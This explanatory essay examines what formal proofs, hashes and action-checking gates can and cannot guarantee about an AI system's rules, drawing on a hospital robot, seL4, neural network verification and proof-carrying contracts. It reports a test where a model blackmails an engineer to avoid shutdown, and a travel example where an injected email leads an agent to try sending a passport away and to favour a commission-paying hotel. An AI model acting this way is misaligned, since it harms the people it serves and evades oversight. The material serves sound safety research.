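# Formal verification and cryptographic commitment as guarantees that an AI system's rules persist

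## What is claimed when a rule is called unalterable

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer system meets a precisely stated condition. A cryptographic commitment is a short published value that fixes a piece of data, so that nobody can later pass off other data as the original. Both techniques offer something testing cannot, because a proof covers every case its assumptions allow, including cases nobody thought to try, and a commitment holds up against people actively trying to cheat.

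Researchers now want to apply these techniques to AI systems that act on their own, such as software agents that spend money or robots that move among people. They hope that a rule (a constraint on what such a system may do or bring about) would then persist, meaning that it would stay the same no matter who or what tried to change it. People who call a rule unalterable usually also want the system to obey it and want nobody to get hurt.

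### A hospital robot and its vocabulary

A robot that carries medicines and blood samples through a hospital might be given the rule "never strike a person". Moxi, a hospital delivery robot from Diligent Robotics, had reportedly made more than 1.25 million deliveries in over 25 hospitals by 2025, according to the review *Collaborative Robotics, Mobile Platforms, and Total Laboratory Automation in Clinical Diagnostics*. In the hospital study *Impact of smart and digital transformation on pharmacy intravenous admixture services*, a delivery robot carried infusions to the wards at 2.0 metres per second, faster than most people walk.

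A learned model steers the robot in this example. The model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from a programmer's instructions. It takes in camera images and outputs a direction and a speed. Engineers can read every number inside it but generally cannot tell from those numbers what it will do when a child on a scooter is in front of the robot.

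"Never strike a person" is an English sentence, and proofs need something more exact. A specification is a precise statement, in a formal language, of what a machine must do. Suppose the robot moves at speed v, takes a time t to react and then brakes at a steady rate b. It travels vt + v²/2b before it stops, so the specification might demand that the distance d to the nearest person always satisfy

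d > vt + v²/2b.

At 2.0 metres per second, with an illustrative reaction time of 0.1 seconds and braking rate of 2 metres per second squared, the right-hand side is 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2 metres. Proving that the robot's software keeps this inequality true also requires a formal model, which is a mathematical description of the robot and the corridor. The model would include, for instance, the braking rate and a limit on how fast people walk towards the robot. If a wet floor reduces braking below the rate in the model, the theorem is still correct, but it no longer applies to this robot.

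A machine-checked proof is written in a formal language, and each step follows fixed logical rules, so a program can confirm it line by line. Finding such a proof may take a lot of work, but checking it is easy. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) compares this to checking a solved puzzle. The difference matters for AI because the party that finds the proof need not be trustworthy. A sound checker will reject every bad proof, no matter how many a hostile system submits.

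Two cryptographic tools, hash functions and digital signatures, by contrast, make changes to a rule detectable. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same data always give the same string, and for a good hash function nobody knows a feasible way to find two inputs that give the same string. If the hospital publishes the hash of its rule file, anyone can recompute it later and detect a change of even one character. A digital signature also links the file to the holder of a secret key, who uses the key to compute a value from the file. Anyone with the matching public key can check that value, and nobody can feasibly produce a valid one without the secret key. Neither tool tests whether the rule is good.

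All of these assurances depend on a trusted base, which is everything that must work as assumed for a guarantee to hold. For the robot, it includes the processor, the proof checker, the secrecy of the signing key and the stated assumptions about brakes and floors. Designers can make the trusted base small and open enough for outsiders to inspect, but nobody can eliminate it.

### Four claims in one sentence

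"The robot is guaranteed to keep this rule" can mean that the rule is unchanged (persistence), that the running system follows it (obedience), that the formal description of the corridor is accurate (fidelity), or that keeping the rule prevents the harm (adequacy). Speakers tend to assert all four at once, but any one of them can fail in ordinary operation while the other three hold.

A rule fails to persist if, for example, a technician halves the required stopping distance in a robot's rule file because the robot keeps stalling in a crowded corridor, then forgets to restore it after the shift. The sensors work and the robot follows its file exactly. When a person steps out 0.7 metres ahead, the robot is still allowed to travel at full speed because the altered rule requires only 0.6 metres. The robot travels 0.2 metres before reacting, brakes over the remaining half metre and hits the person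 at about 1.4 metres per second. The original rule would have prevented this. Outsiders might also interfere. The security company Cynerio found five flaws, since patched, in Aethon's TUG hospital robots that could have let attackers disrupt patient care, as reported in CyberScoop's *Hospital hallway robots get patches for potentially serious bugs*.

A system can break a rule even when the file containing the rule is intact. Suppose the program that checks each speed command against the rule runs out of memory and crashes, while the motors keep accepting commands from the learned model. The learned model usually brakes for people even without the check, but this time it does not. Hashing the rule file the next day will still show that it is unaltered.

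Fidelity fails if, for example, a patient is lying on the floor after a fall, below the level that the robot's laser scanner sweeps, and the robot's record puts the nearest person nine metres away. The inequality holds comfortably for the recorded distance, so the robot drives on at full speed and hits the patient while fully complying with its specification.

On 26 October 2026, a delivery robot in Tallinn entered a pedestrian crossing against a red light. Its operator, Starship Technologies, attributed the misread signal to night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the pedestrian and vehicle signals, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*. The company gave this explanation while it was still investigating. If the explanation is right, a proof about the robot's software would have helped only if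 the proof's assumptions had covered advertisements that look like traffic lights.

The same incident also shows how adequacy fails. *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (Daily Baltic, 2026) reports that a bus driver braked sharply for the robot, standing passengers fell, and up to nine people were injured. No report describes the robot touching any of them. If its only rule had been "never strike a person", it would have kept that rule, because the rule does not cover red lights. A clearer case, with no misreading, could occur in a hospital. The robot correctly stops for a visitor but blocks a doorway just as a resuscitation team needs to get through. It strikes nobody, but a patient waits longer for help. The rule was a stand-in for a requirement, which is what people want to be true in the world, in this case that nobody comes to harm.

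Ciliberto and colleagues, from whom the words fidelity and adequacy come, put the connection into symbols. Let w be the actual state of the world and s the state that the system has on record. Write C(s) when the recorded state complies with the rule, ρ(w, s) when the record is a valid description of the world, and Safe(w) when the world is as people want it. Fidelity means that ρ(w, s) stays true while the system runs. Adequacy is the implication

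ρ(w, s) and C(s) ⟹ Safe(w).

Their main theorem establishes obedience, meaning that C(s) holds at every instant, for any AI agent, including a malicious one, provided that the proof checker is sound, the descriptions of what each action can do are complete, and the surrounding software runs as designed. Concluding Safe(w) also requires establishing fidelity and adequacy. In one of their examples, a record that a payment was within budget does not rule out extra fees charged by the service. Persistence has no symbol of its own in the implication because it concerns C itself, namely whether the condition tested next year is still the one that people agreed to.

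The four claims need different evidence. Hashes and signatures can support a claim of persistence, and proofs about software can support a claim of obedience. Fidelity depends on sensors, maintenance and measurement in real corridors. Adequacy depends partly on logic, but also on judgement about which harms count, which calculation can't replace.

### Guarantees and trained dispositions

Developers write most rules for today's AI systems in ordinary language and train the model to follow them, without formal verification or cryptographic commitment. The best-known example is *Claude's Constitution* (2026), by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, which sets out the values and conduct Anthropic wants from its Claude models and is used in training them. It lists a few hard constraints, such as never helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties, and describes them as lines that should "never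 be crossed regardless of context, instructions, or seemingly compelling arguments". The wording is absolute, but the constraints are taught through training, and according to the preface, Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals".

Askell and colleagues do not claim persistence, since they expect the text to change in important ways. They also acknowledge that Claude could unknowingly contribute to a catastrophe such as a pandemic without violating any hard constraint, so fidelity and adequacy could still fail.

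In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic measured how much training reduces a model's misconduct. In one test, a model at a fictional company can avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, mixed with stories of AI systems behaving well, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In another experiment, they trained on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resists temptations much like those in the tests, and the average rate of misconduct over three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

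These are large improvements in how often failures occur, but even a measured rate of zero doesn't rule out failure. If a system passes 1,000 independent trials without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below roughly 0.3%, but only for situations drawn in the same way as the trials. An attacker looks for other situations. Kutasov and colleagues found a similar problem without an attacker. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on scenarios similar to the test, yet in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 scored 0% on their tests, and they write that this is "not a guarantee of safety across all possible situations".

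*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) recalls that roboticists, asked in 2009 why they did not build in Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, answered that "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" A learned model that processes language removes that obstacle. The researchers place plain-language safety rules at the start of the model's input, score its answers on a benchmark named ASIMOV, and improve the scores by amending the rules automatically. This method would make it easy to keep the hospital robot's rules unchanged, but it would not ensure that the robot obeyed them. Anyone could hash the text of the rules to confirm that it had not changed, and the model might still drive the robot into someone.

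There is, however, a good argument for relying on dispositions. Askell and colleagues prefer cultivated judgement to strict rules in most matters because rules often fail to cover every situation. For example, a well-trained learned model might back out of the resuscitation team's way at the doorway even though nobody had written a rule about doorways, whereas a proof about stopping distances would not help the team. A hospital can both train the model as well as possible and put a gate around it, a program outside the model that lets an action run only if the action passes a check. The guarantee then applies to the gate, and the model's good habits cover some of what the gate's specification leaves out.

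### Where the hope came from

Alan Turing gave a precise account of computation in 1936 and showed how to prove an algorithm correct (Tegmark and Omohundro, *Provably Safe Systems*, 2023). Formal methods became a separate field in the 1980s, and by 2000 engineers routinely used automatic provers to check chip designs and critical software. In the late 1990s the computer scientist George Necula introduced proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof of its safety. The recipient checks the proof before running the program, and so does not have to trust whoever wrote it.

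That last step attracted people worried about AI. Tegmark and Omohundro observe that no system, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood, and they propose that powerful hardware should run only code that has a proof of compliance. The following year, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) generalised the programme into three parts: a world model, which is a formal model of the system's surroundings; a safety specification; and a verifier that produces a quantitative guarantee. The guarantee is that the AI system satisfies the specification "with respect to the world model", and critics have disputed how much of the physical world such a model can capture. Both proposals draw on the success of formal proof in ordinary software. A leading example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which its makers built together with formal proofs of its properties through what Tegmark and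 Omohundro call "gargantuan effort".

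## What a formal proof establishes about software

Verification researchers usually ask whether a system S, running in an environment E, satisfies a property φ. For the hospital robot, S could be the program that limits its speed, E the commands and sensor readings the program receives, and φ the condition that the speed never exceeds a maximum. A proof settles the question for one choice of S, E and φ, each of which is a mathematical description.

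### A speed limiter, proved in full

Suppose the learned model asks several times a second for a change of speed a. The limiter takes the current speed v and sets the next speed v′ to

v′ = min(v + a, v_max).

The claim is that v ≤ v_max at every step. This condition is an invariant, meaning it holds at the start and every permitted step preserves it. The proof is by induction.

Base case: the robot starts at rest, so v = 0. Since v_max is a positive number, v ≤ v_max.

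For the inductive step, we assume that v ≤ v_max at some step. The next speed, v′, is the smaller of v + a and v_max, so v′ ≤ v_max.

The condition holds at the start, so it holds after one step, then after two, and so on for as long as the robot runs. The proof assumes nothing about a. The learned model could output an extra 50 metres per second, by mistake or because someone had tampered with it, and the bound would still hold. So a few lines of proof about a small program can cover a neural network that nobody understands. Moon and Varshney's *Containment Verification* (2026) applies the same idea to software agents. It proves a theorem about the program that carries out an agent's actions, and the theorem holds whatever the agent requests.

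Most invariants take more work to prove. A different limiter might add 0.5 metres per second whenever the speed is below 2.0 and otherwise leave it alone. Starting from rest, the robot speeds up to 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and then 2.0, where it stays, so it never exceeds 2.0. Yet induction on "v ≤ 2.0" fails, because a speed of 1.8 satisfies the condition and the next step gives 2.3. The robot never travels at 1.8, but the assumption in the inductive step doesn't exclude it. Induction works on the stronger condition "v is a multiple of 0.5 and at most 2.0", because every step preserves it. In real software, much of the work of a proof is finding these stronger conditions.

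The theorem about the original limiter is also narrower than it looks, because it sets no lower bound on velocity. If the robot is moving at 1 metre per second and the learned model outputs a = −6, the limiter returns −5 and the robot reverses at 5 metres per second, which still satisfies v ≤ v_max. An engineer who notices this can add a lower bound and prove that the limiter respects it.

Suppose the robot measures its speed with a small free-running wheel whose rubber has worn smooth, so that it slips and turns 20% too slowly. The motor controller adds power until the measured speed matches the command, so when the limiter sets the command to 2.0 metres per second, the robot travels at 2.5. With the reaction time and braking rate used earlier, it needs 1.8 metres to stop instead of 1.2. As with the wet floor, the theorem no longer applies to this robot, because v in the proof is the number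 in the robot's memory, not its actual speed. Proving more about the limiter would not help, and someone has to inspect the wheel or fit a second sensor.

### The seL4 kernel

Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) applied formal proof to seL4, an operating-system kernel that people actually use. A kernel is the core program that allocates memory and processor time and keeps other programs from interfering with one another. In *seL4*, they wrote an abstract specification of what each request to the kernel should do, then proved that the kernel's C code never behaves in a way the specification forbids. The kernel therefore never overruns a buffer, follows an invalid pointer or gets stuck in an endless loop. Testing had found 16 defects in the code, and the proof work uncovered another 144.

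*AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that the proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C, or 23 lines of proof for every line of program. The team behind the verification language Dafny (2025) gives a lower ratio, eight to one, for CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness. Even at that ratio, few companies would fund a proof for ordinary software.

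Klein and colleagues listed what they had assumed without proof: the C compiler, about 600 lines of low-level assembly code, the code that starts the machine, and the hardware, including the correct handling of its memory caches. Sewell, Myreen and Klein (2013), in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, later removed the need to assume the compiler was correct by proving that the compiled program matched the C code, but they still had to assume the hardware was. In some memory chips, rapidly reading one row of cells many times can flip bits in neighbouring rows, an effect called Rowhammer. If a flipped bit changed the robot's stored v_max from 2 to 3, the rule would change even though the kernel was verified, because the proof applies only if memory keeps what programs store in it.

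### Bugs in verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined whether such assumptions hold in practice by looking for bugs in three programs that came with proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each runs on several computers and has to keep their data consistent, which is hard to get right. The researchers found 16 bugs by reading and testing the code. Some crashed servers, and others returned wrong results to users.

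Eleven of the bugs were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the proved part to the operating system and the network. For example, Chapar's proof assumed that no message arrives twice, but the connecting code used a network protocol that occasionally delivers duplicates, which could leave the data inconsistent. Three more bugs were in the specifications and two were in the verification tools. Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the protocol code that the proofs covered, whereas bug reports for comparable unverified systems included protocol bugs.

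The proved code held up in these three research systems, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a proof, though the sample is small and a count of known bugs is only a lower bound. Testers can also use the pattern to decide where to look. The researchers built a testing tool aimed at the assumptions around the proved code, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. In the robot, the most suspicious place would be the driver software between the limiter and the motors. If the driver read the limiter's output in the wrong units, the motors could exceed the limit even though the proof about the limiter was correct.

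### Rice's theorem

A more general objection is that a result in computer science rules out guarantees about software. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

The robot example illustrates the argument simply. Suppose a tool could tell, for any program, whether it will ever command more than 2.0 metres per second. For any program P, we could build a new program that runs P with the motors disconnected and, if P finishes, commands 3.0 metres per second. The new program breaks the limit if and only if P finishes. The tool would therefore reveal whether P finishes, but Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for all programs.

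The theorem is correct, but it concerns a tool that must handle every program. An engineer needs a proof about only one program and can choose which one. The speed limiter was easy to prove correct because its last operation is a minimum, and the designers of seL4 shaped their kernel with the proof in mind. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (zoep, 2026) recounts that a universal proof machine turned out to be impossible in its strongest form, and that people built useful proof assistants anyway. A hospital can refuse to run any program that arrives without a valid proof. It will then turn away some harmless programs, which is inconvenient but doesn't make the hospital less safe.

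Rice's theorem is an obstacle when a system has to judge arbitrary code that it did not design, and systems that try to reason about their own successors face a related difficulty. The theorem does not rule out verifying a single pass through an ordinary neural network, which always finishes after a fixed number of calculations. The obstacle in that case is the amount of computation that verification requires.

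### What can be proved about a neural network

The best-studied property of neural networks is local robustness. Take an image x₀ that the network labels correctly, and a small number ε. The network f is robust at x₀ if

‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε ⟹ f(x) and f(x₀) give the same label,

where the left-hand side means that no pixel differs by more than ε. For the robot, a proof of this would rule out that faint noise on one particular picture of a patient makes the patient vanish. Researchers can also prove output bounds, for example that the commanded speed stays below some value for every input in a given range.

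A toy network shows how these proofs work and why they get expensive. Let it set the speed y from the clear distance x ahead by

y = x − max(0, x − 2).

Suppose y = x − max(0, x − 2), where x lies between 1 and 3, and the task is to prove y ≤ 2. The term max(0, x − 2) is a typical artificial neuron, which is off, with value 0, until its input x − 2 turns positive. The quick method bounds x and the neuron separately. The neuron's value lies between 0 and 1, so y lies between 1 − 1 = 0 and 3 − 0 = 3. This range is correct but too loose to prove y ≤ 2, because its upper end assumes the neuron is off when x = 3, when it is actually on. The careful method considers the neuron's two states separately. If the neuron is off, x is at most 2, so y = x ≤ 2. If it is on, y = x − (x − 2) = 2. But each neuron whose state is uncertain can double the number of cases, so 50 such neurons can give 2⁵⁰ cases,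 about a million billion.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, showed that the general problem for networks of this type is NP-complete, so no known method avoids such explosions in the worst case. They still proved useful properties of an experimental aircraft collision-avoidance system made up of 45 networks with 300 neurons each. For 42 of the networks, they proved that, within stated ranges of distance and speed, the network never selects "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. They could state this property because the inputs were distances, angles and speeds.

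Verification programs have since become much faster by tightening the quick bounds and splitting only where necessary. The tool α,β-CROWN won the field's annual competition every year from 2021 to 2025. It can handle some image-recognition networks with millions of parameters, but learned models that steer robots by camera and spoken instruction often have billions.

For language models, researchers have mostly moved from proving that a rule is never broken to measuring or bounding how often it is. Moon and Varshney describe several such efforts. BEAVER, from 2025, computes guaranteed bounds on the probability that a model's output satisfies a constraint, such as revealing no personal information. It handles constraints that a partial answer can break irreversibly, so it can rule out all continuations of that answer at once. Lumos, from 2026, runs statistical tests over whole families of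 prompts, including driving scenes for models that process images. Like any test result, such bounds apply only to the kinds of input that the researchers specified.

"Does not harm people" is harder to state formally than any of these properties. A network that steers by camera receives pixels and returns a direction and a speed. Stating the property would require a formula that picks out, from all possible arrays of pixels, those that show a person. If engineers had such a formula, they would hardly need to train a network to recognise people. Local robustness avoids this problem by starting from a picture that a human has already labelled, so it covers only pictures very similar to that one. It also guarantees only that the network treats those pictures consistently, not that it treats them correctly. If a network mistakes a patient on the floor for a shadow, it can be proved to make the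 same mistake on every similar picture. Harm also depends on the circumstances in which the network acts. A command to drive at 1 metre per second is harmless in an empty corridor but dangerous if a child is about to run out of a doorway.

### Proofs written by AI

In conventional software, where the properties are easier to state, the main obstacle used to be the cost of producing the proofs. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argued that language models would remove this obstacle, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof they write and they can then try again. Events in 2026 have largely confirmed this.

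In February the company Theorem reported that AI had translated all 1,276 statements of a textbook from one proof language, Rocq, into another, Lean, with a verified result. This took about two person-days of human effort, while the company estimated that translating by hand would have taken 2.75 person-years. Textbook material is tidier than working software, but in October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presented work with Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

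The team began with existing fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of semi-random inputs and wait for a crash. Each test has an entry point, a small program that passes a string of bytes to the library. The team turned "none of the inputs we tried caused a crash" into the theorem "no input under 64 megabytes causes a crash". There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, far too many to test. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the theorems cover 239 entry points, rule out memory errors and failed internal checks as well as crashes, and took a few weeks. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives the total length as about 180 million lines of Rocq. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including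 a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured text files.

According to EconoTimes, the guarantees apply only to a formal model of a computer with a RISC-V processor, a fixed amount of memory and the Linux operating system, running one thread of instructions at a time. Most servers and phones use other processors, on which the same library compiles to different machine code. The proofs cover only the stated entry points and do not establish that the libraries are otherwise free of bugs. Claude could not prove some targets, and Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those. The property is also weak, since a library that returned a wrong answer to every question would satisfy it as long as it always exited normally and passed its own internal checks.

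Google DeepMind set out to prove a more demanding property in November. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of AI agents that proved security guarantees for libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app. One guarantee is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a key today can't read yesterday's messages. Another is post-compromise security, which means that a conversation becomes private again some time after an intruder has had access to a device.

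An agent working under human guidance first wrote the specifications in Lean. Other agents then searched for proofs without supervision, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's small core program had checked it against the approved specification. The result was about 6.5 million lines of proof code, although *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), the announcement published the same day, gives the figure as "over three million lines". People don't need to read the proof code, but they do have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description, three times the length of the whole seL4 kernel. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* reports that humans reviewed every specification and that the project took four weeks.

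These proofs are about machine code, the instructions that the processor executes, so they don't require trusting the compiler. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) gives the same reason for a machine-code proof about a complete program on x86 processors, which are common in PCs and servers. Machine code is much longer and harder to read than source code, so before AI few people would have been willing to write millions of lines of proof about it.

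In the Signal project, the agents worked on a test program built around the library for conversations between two people, not on all of libsignal, as EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* lists further exclusions, including group chats, the phone apps, key generation and leaks through timing or power consumption. The proofs also assume that the underlying encryption methods are sound. The method now takes little human labour, but Google calls it computationally demanding, and Chaudhuri sees "a long distance to go" before it can cover all the world's software.

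Large proofs also need organisation. When Claude agents tried to write a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic found that early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped cooperating. They succeeded after moving to a platform that kept a map of all the statements and their dependencies, which the agents used to choose what to prove next. A program such as the robot's speed limiter is tiny by comparison, and with tools like these its makers could probably verify it down to the machine code within days.

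### What cheaper proofs leave undone

The makers would still have to decide what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the bottleneck has moved to specifying and modelling. They discuss an Anthropic engineer who had Claude formalise a piece of software and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They write that the bugs were real, but that a run like this does not yet answer the question "is this code correct?"

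A theorem about data compression makes the difficulty concrete. Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, reports that a general-purpose AI converted the compression library zlib to Lean and proved that

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

for every compression level and all data under a gigabyte. This is a valuable guarantee, since nobody wants to lose a file. But a "compressor" that left every file exactly as it was, paired with a "decompressor" that did likewise, would satisfy the formula perfectly. The AI's version also passed zlib's test suite, so it is no such fraud. The formula alone could not have told the two apart.

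Professional specification writers make subtler mistakes of this type. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used AI agents to audit CLEVER, a collection of problems for testing whether AI can write programs together with proofs. They judged the reference specification arguably wrong in 80 of 161 entries. If a specification is wrong, an AI can prove that its program meets it without showing that the program does what was intended. These were short textbook-style tasks, with nothing as hard to specify as a hospital corridor.

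Often nobody has written a specification for the software. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with errors in which software violates an implicit rule about how it should work. Such errors rarely cause a crash, so automated tools mostly miss them, and the no-crash theorems would miss them too. Software that lets any visitor's phone change a robot's destination might never crash, and a prover could not flag the flaw until someone had specified who may give the robot orders.

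A checker can automatically reject a false proof, but no comparable program exists for rejecting a specification that fails to capture what people want. Some partial tests do exist. The DeepMind team put two long-fixed Signal bugs back into a copy of the code, and the system proved both faulty versions insecure, so the specifications were strong enough to exclude at least those two bugs. Moon and Varshney automatically discard specifications that hold trivially or cannot distinguish good behaviour from bad. Tests like these would expose a speed rule that omits reversing, provided somebody thought to test a reversing robot. They would not find the worn wheel, because the proof assumes that the measured speed is right.

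## Checking each action against the rule

The proof about the speed limiter held for any command the learned model could send, because every command had to pass through the limiter before it reached the motors. A gate applies the same idea to actions in general. The theorem is about the gate, so it holds regardless of the learned model's goals, what it learned in training or whether someone has tricked it. Moon and Varshney compare this to a pressure relief valve, which opens at a set pressure whatever caused the pressure to rise.

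Somebody still has to show that an action is safe before the gate lets it through. The designers can work this out in advance for every situation, write a list of permissions, or leave the work to the AI system and have the gate require a proof.

### Proofs attached to actions

Necula's proof-carrying code requires a program to come with a proof that it meets safety conditions set by the recipient. The recipient checks the proof against the program that arrived. If someone altered the program on the way, either the check fails and the recipient rejects the program, or the proof is still valid and the altered program also meets the conditions.

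Nobody knows how to produce a proof like this covering everything a learned model might do, so Ciliberto and colleagues ask for a proof of each action instead. In their design, Proof-Carrying Contracts, an AI agent attaches a machine-checkable proof to every tool call, such as a booking or a payment. A gate called the Airlock checks the proof and makes the call only if the proof is correct.

Their main example is a travel contract. A family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The family can't inspect the agency's agent, which may favour hotels that pay the agency a commission. The contract has three clauses, which must hold at every instant:

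- spending commitments, including fees, total at most 2,000 euros
- the passport goes only to the consulate
- every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

No formula can determine whether a hotel is nice, so when the family and the agency sign, they agree on an AI model and a prompt that will rate hotels from photos and reviews, and they accept its ratings as final. The Airlock holds the passport and the agency's 300-euro fee in escrow. Once the agent proves that all three nights are booked and the visa has come through, the Airlock pays the agency without asking the family again. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the 300 euros back.

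### What the agent has to prove

Each tool comes with a tool model, a formal model of what a call might do. It is a relation D(i, s, s′), which holds if calling the tool with input i from recorded state s could lead to state s′ at any moment during the call. For a booking, the model has to include success, failure, a request that hangs halfway, and changes that the call doesn't cause, such as another hotel cancelling an earlier reservation.

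The Airlock combines the tool model with the contract's condition C to form the obligation, which is the statement that the agent must prove:

For every active state s that satisfies C and matches what the agent can see,
(1) D(i, s, s′) holds for at least one s′, and
(2) C(s′) holds for every s′ such that D(i, s, s′).

Part 2 means that no possible outcome of the call would break the contract. Without Part 1, the Airlock would allow a call whose effects nobody had described, because "every outcome satisfies C" is automatically true when the tool model lists no outcomes. The proof has to cover every state that matches the agent's view because some facts, such as the contents of the passport, are hidden from the agent.

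The Airlock writes the proof obligation itself, because otherwise an agent could submit a valid proof of an easier statement. The world changes while the agent works on a proof, so the proof must remain valid for a stated number of the Airlock's control cycles. After that, the request expires.

Suppose the agent has not yet spent anything, and the Hotel Aurora has a recorded rating of 8. The agent asks to book the first night for up to 900 euros. In every outcome that the tool model allows, spending is at most 900 euros, the passport has not been sent anywhere, and the only hotel that might be on the list has a rating of 8. All the clauses hold, so the agent can prove the obligation with a short check of cases, and the Airlock makes the booking. The agent now has 1,100 euros to divide between the other two nights in any way.

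Later, the agent downloads an email, supposedly from the visa office, asking it to send the passport to an unfamiliar address. This is a prompt injection, text planted to redirect an AI system, and it works on the agent, which asks the Airlock to send the passport. According to the tool model, the call could add that address to the passport's recipients. The contract allows only the consulate, so the obligation is false, and a sound checker accepts no proof of a false statement. This protection doesn't depend on detecting fake emails, which the Airlock can't do.

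The agent also tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. At 260 euros a night it is well within budget, but its rating is 5. That rating is recorded, so asking again returns the same number. These checks are only as reliable as the ratings, though. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that a hotel could write its description to get a favourable score, and a proof that relied on that score would still be valid.

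### Theorem 1 and its assumptions

Theorem 1 of Proof-Carrying Contracts states that C holds at every instant from the start of the contract until it closes, for any sequence of requests and proofs. It has four assumptions:

- The checker is sound, so it accepts only proofs of true statements.
- The tool models are complete. They may include states that never occur, but they include every state that a call can actually reach.
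- The Airlock has a control routine, which runs between the agent's calls. The routine starts the contract only in a state that satisfies C, and from any such state it keeps C true.
- The Airlock runs as written. For example, the call that it makes is the same call whose proof it checked.

The proof is by induction, as for the speed limiter. The contract starts in a state that satisfies C. Suppose C holds when some operation begins. If the operation is a control step, C still holds afterward by the assumption about the control routine. If it is a call by the agent, the Airlock has accepted a proof of the obligation. The checker is sound, so every outcome in the tool model satisfies C. The tool model is complete, so the actual outcome is one of these. In both cases C holds when the next operation begins, whatever the agent's intentions or abilities.

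The assumption that tool models are complete is probably the hardest to secure, because the models describe services that other people run. Suppose the tool model for bookings allows one charge per call, but the booking software retries after a timeout and the hotel accepts both attempts. The agent has already committed 900 euros and books a second night for 700. The total should be 1,600 euros but is 2,300, which breaks the contract even though every proof was correct. Duplicate messages undermined Chapar's proof in much the same way. A more cautious tool model would allow for two charges, but the Airlock would then refuse the 700-euro booking even when the software would have charged only once.

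Even with complete tool models, Theorem 1 covers only the recorded state, and conclusions about the world also need fidelity and adequacy. Ciliberto and colleagues have formalised the framework in Lean, but they have not yet measured whether agents can find the proofs in time and at a reasonable cost. They want a future evaluation to count refused calls and completed tasks as well as violations, because a gate that refuses every call would otherwise get a perfect score.

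### Shields

With a shield, a program works out in advance which actions are safe, so the agent doesn't have to supply proofs. Bloem and colleagues described the technique in 2015, and researchers later applied it to systems that learn by trial and error.

Suppose a robot is moving along a corridor divided into cells, toward a person standing still at the far end. At each step, it can keep its speed or change it by one, up to a maximum of two cells per step, and it then moves that many cells. If it is three cells from the person at speed 1 and speeds up to 2, it will be one cell away after the move. It hasn't hit anyone, but it can only slow to speed 1, so its next move will hit the person.

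To find such traps, the program works backwards. It marks all the collisions, then marks every state in which all the available actions could lead to a marked state, and repeats the second step until it finds nothing new to mark. While the robot is running, the shield blocks any action that could lead to a marked state, so it doesn't let the robot speed up when it is three cells away. Every unmarked state has at least one safe action, so the shield always leaves the robot one.

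The drawback is the size of the calculation. Ten people who can each be in any of 100 cells give 100¹⁰ arrangements, or a hundred billion billion, without counting the robot. Researchers have found ways to avoid listing every state, including for continuous motion, but a shield can still cover only systems that its analysis can handle. A proof-checking gate needs a proof only about the agent's current proposed action.

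### Permissions and solvers

NVIDIA's OpenShell runs AI agents in a restricted environment and uses an authorization policy, a set of rules about which requests are allowed. According to NVIDIA, its policy engine evaluates each action by the program making it, the destination, the method and the path, so it can let an agent read from a service without letting it write there. An agent that reaches a limit can propose a policy change, and a person decides whether to approve it.

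An agent that works for days may propose many changes, and a reviewer can easily lose track of what they permit in combination. For this problem, Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, presents NVIDIA's policy prover. It relies on a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. To find out whether a new policy N allows anything that the old policy O did not, the solver looks for a request x such that

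N(x) and not O(x).

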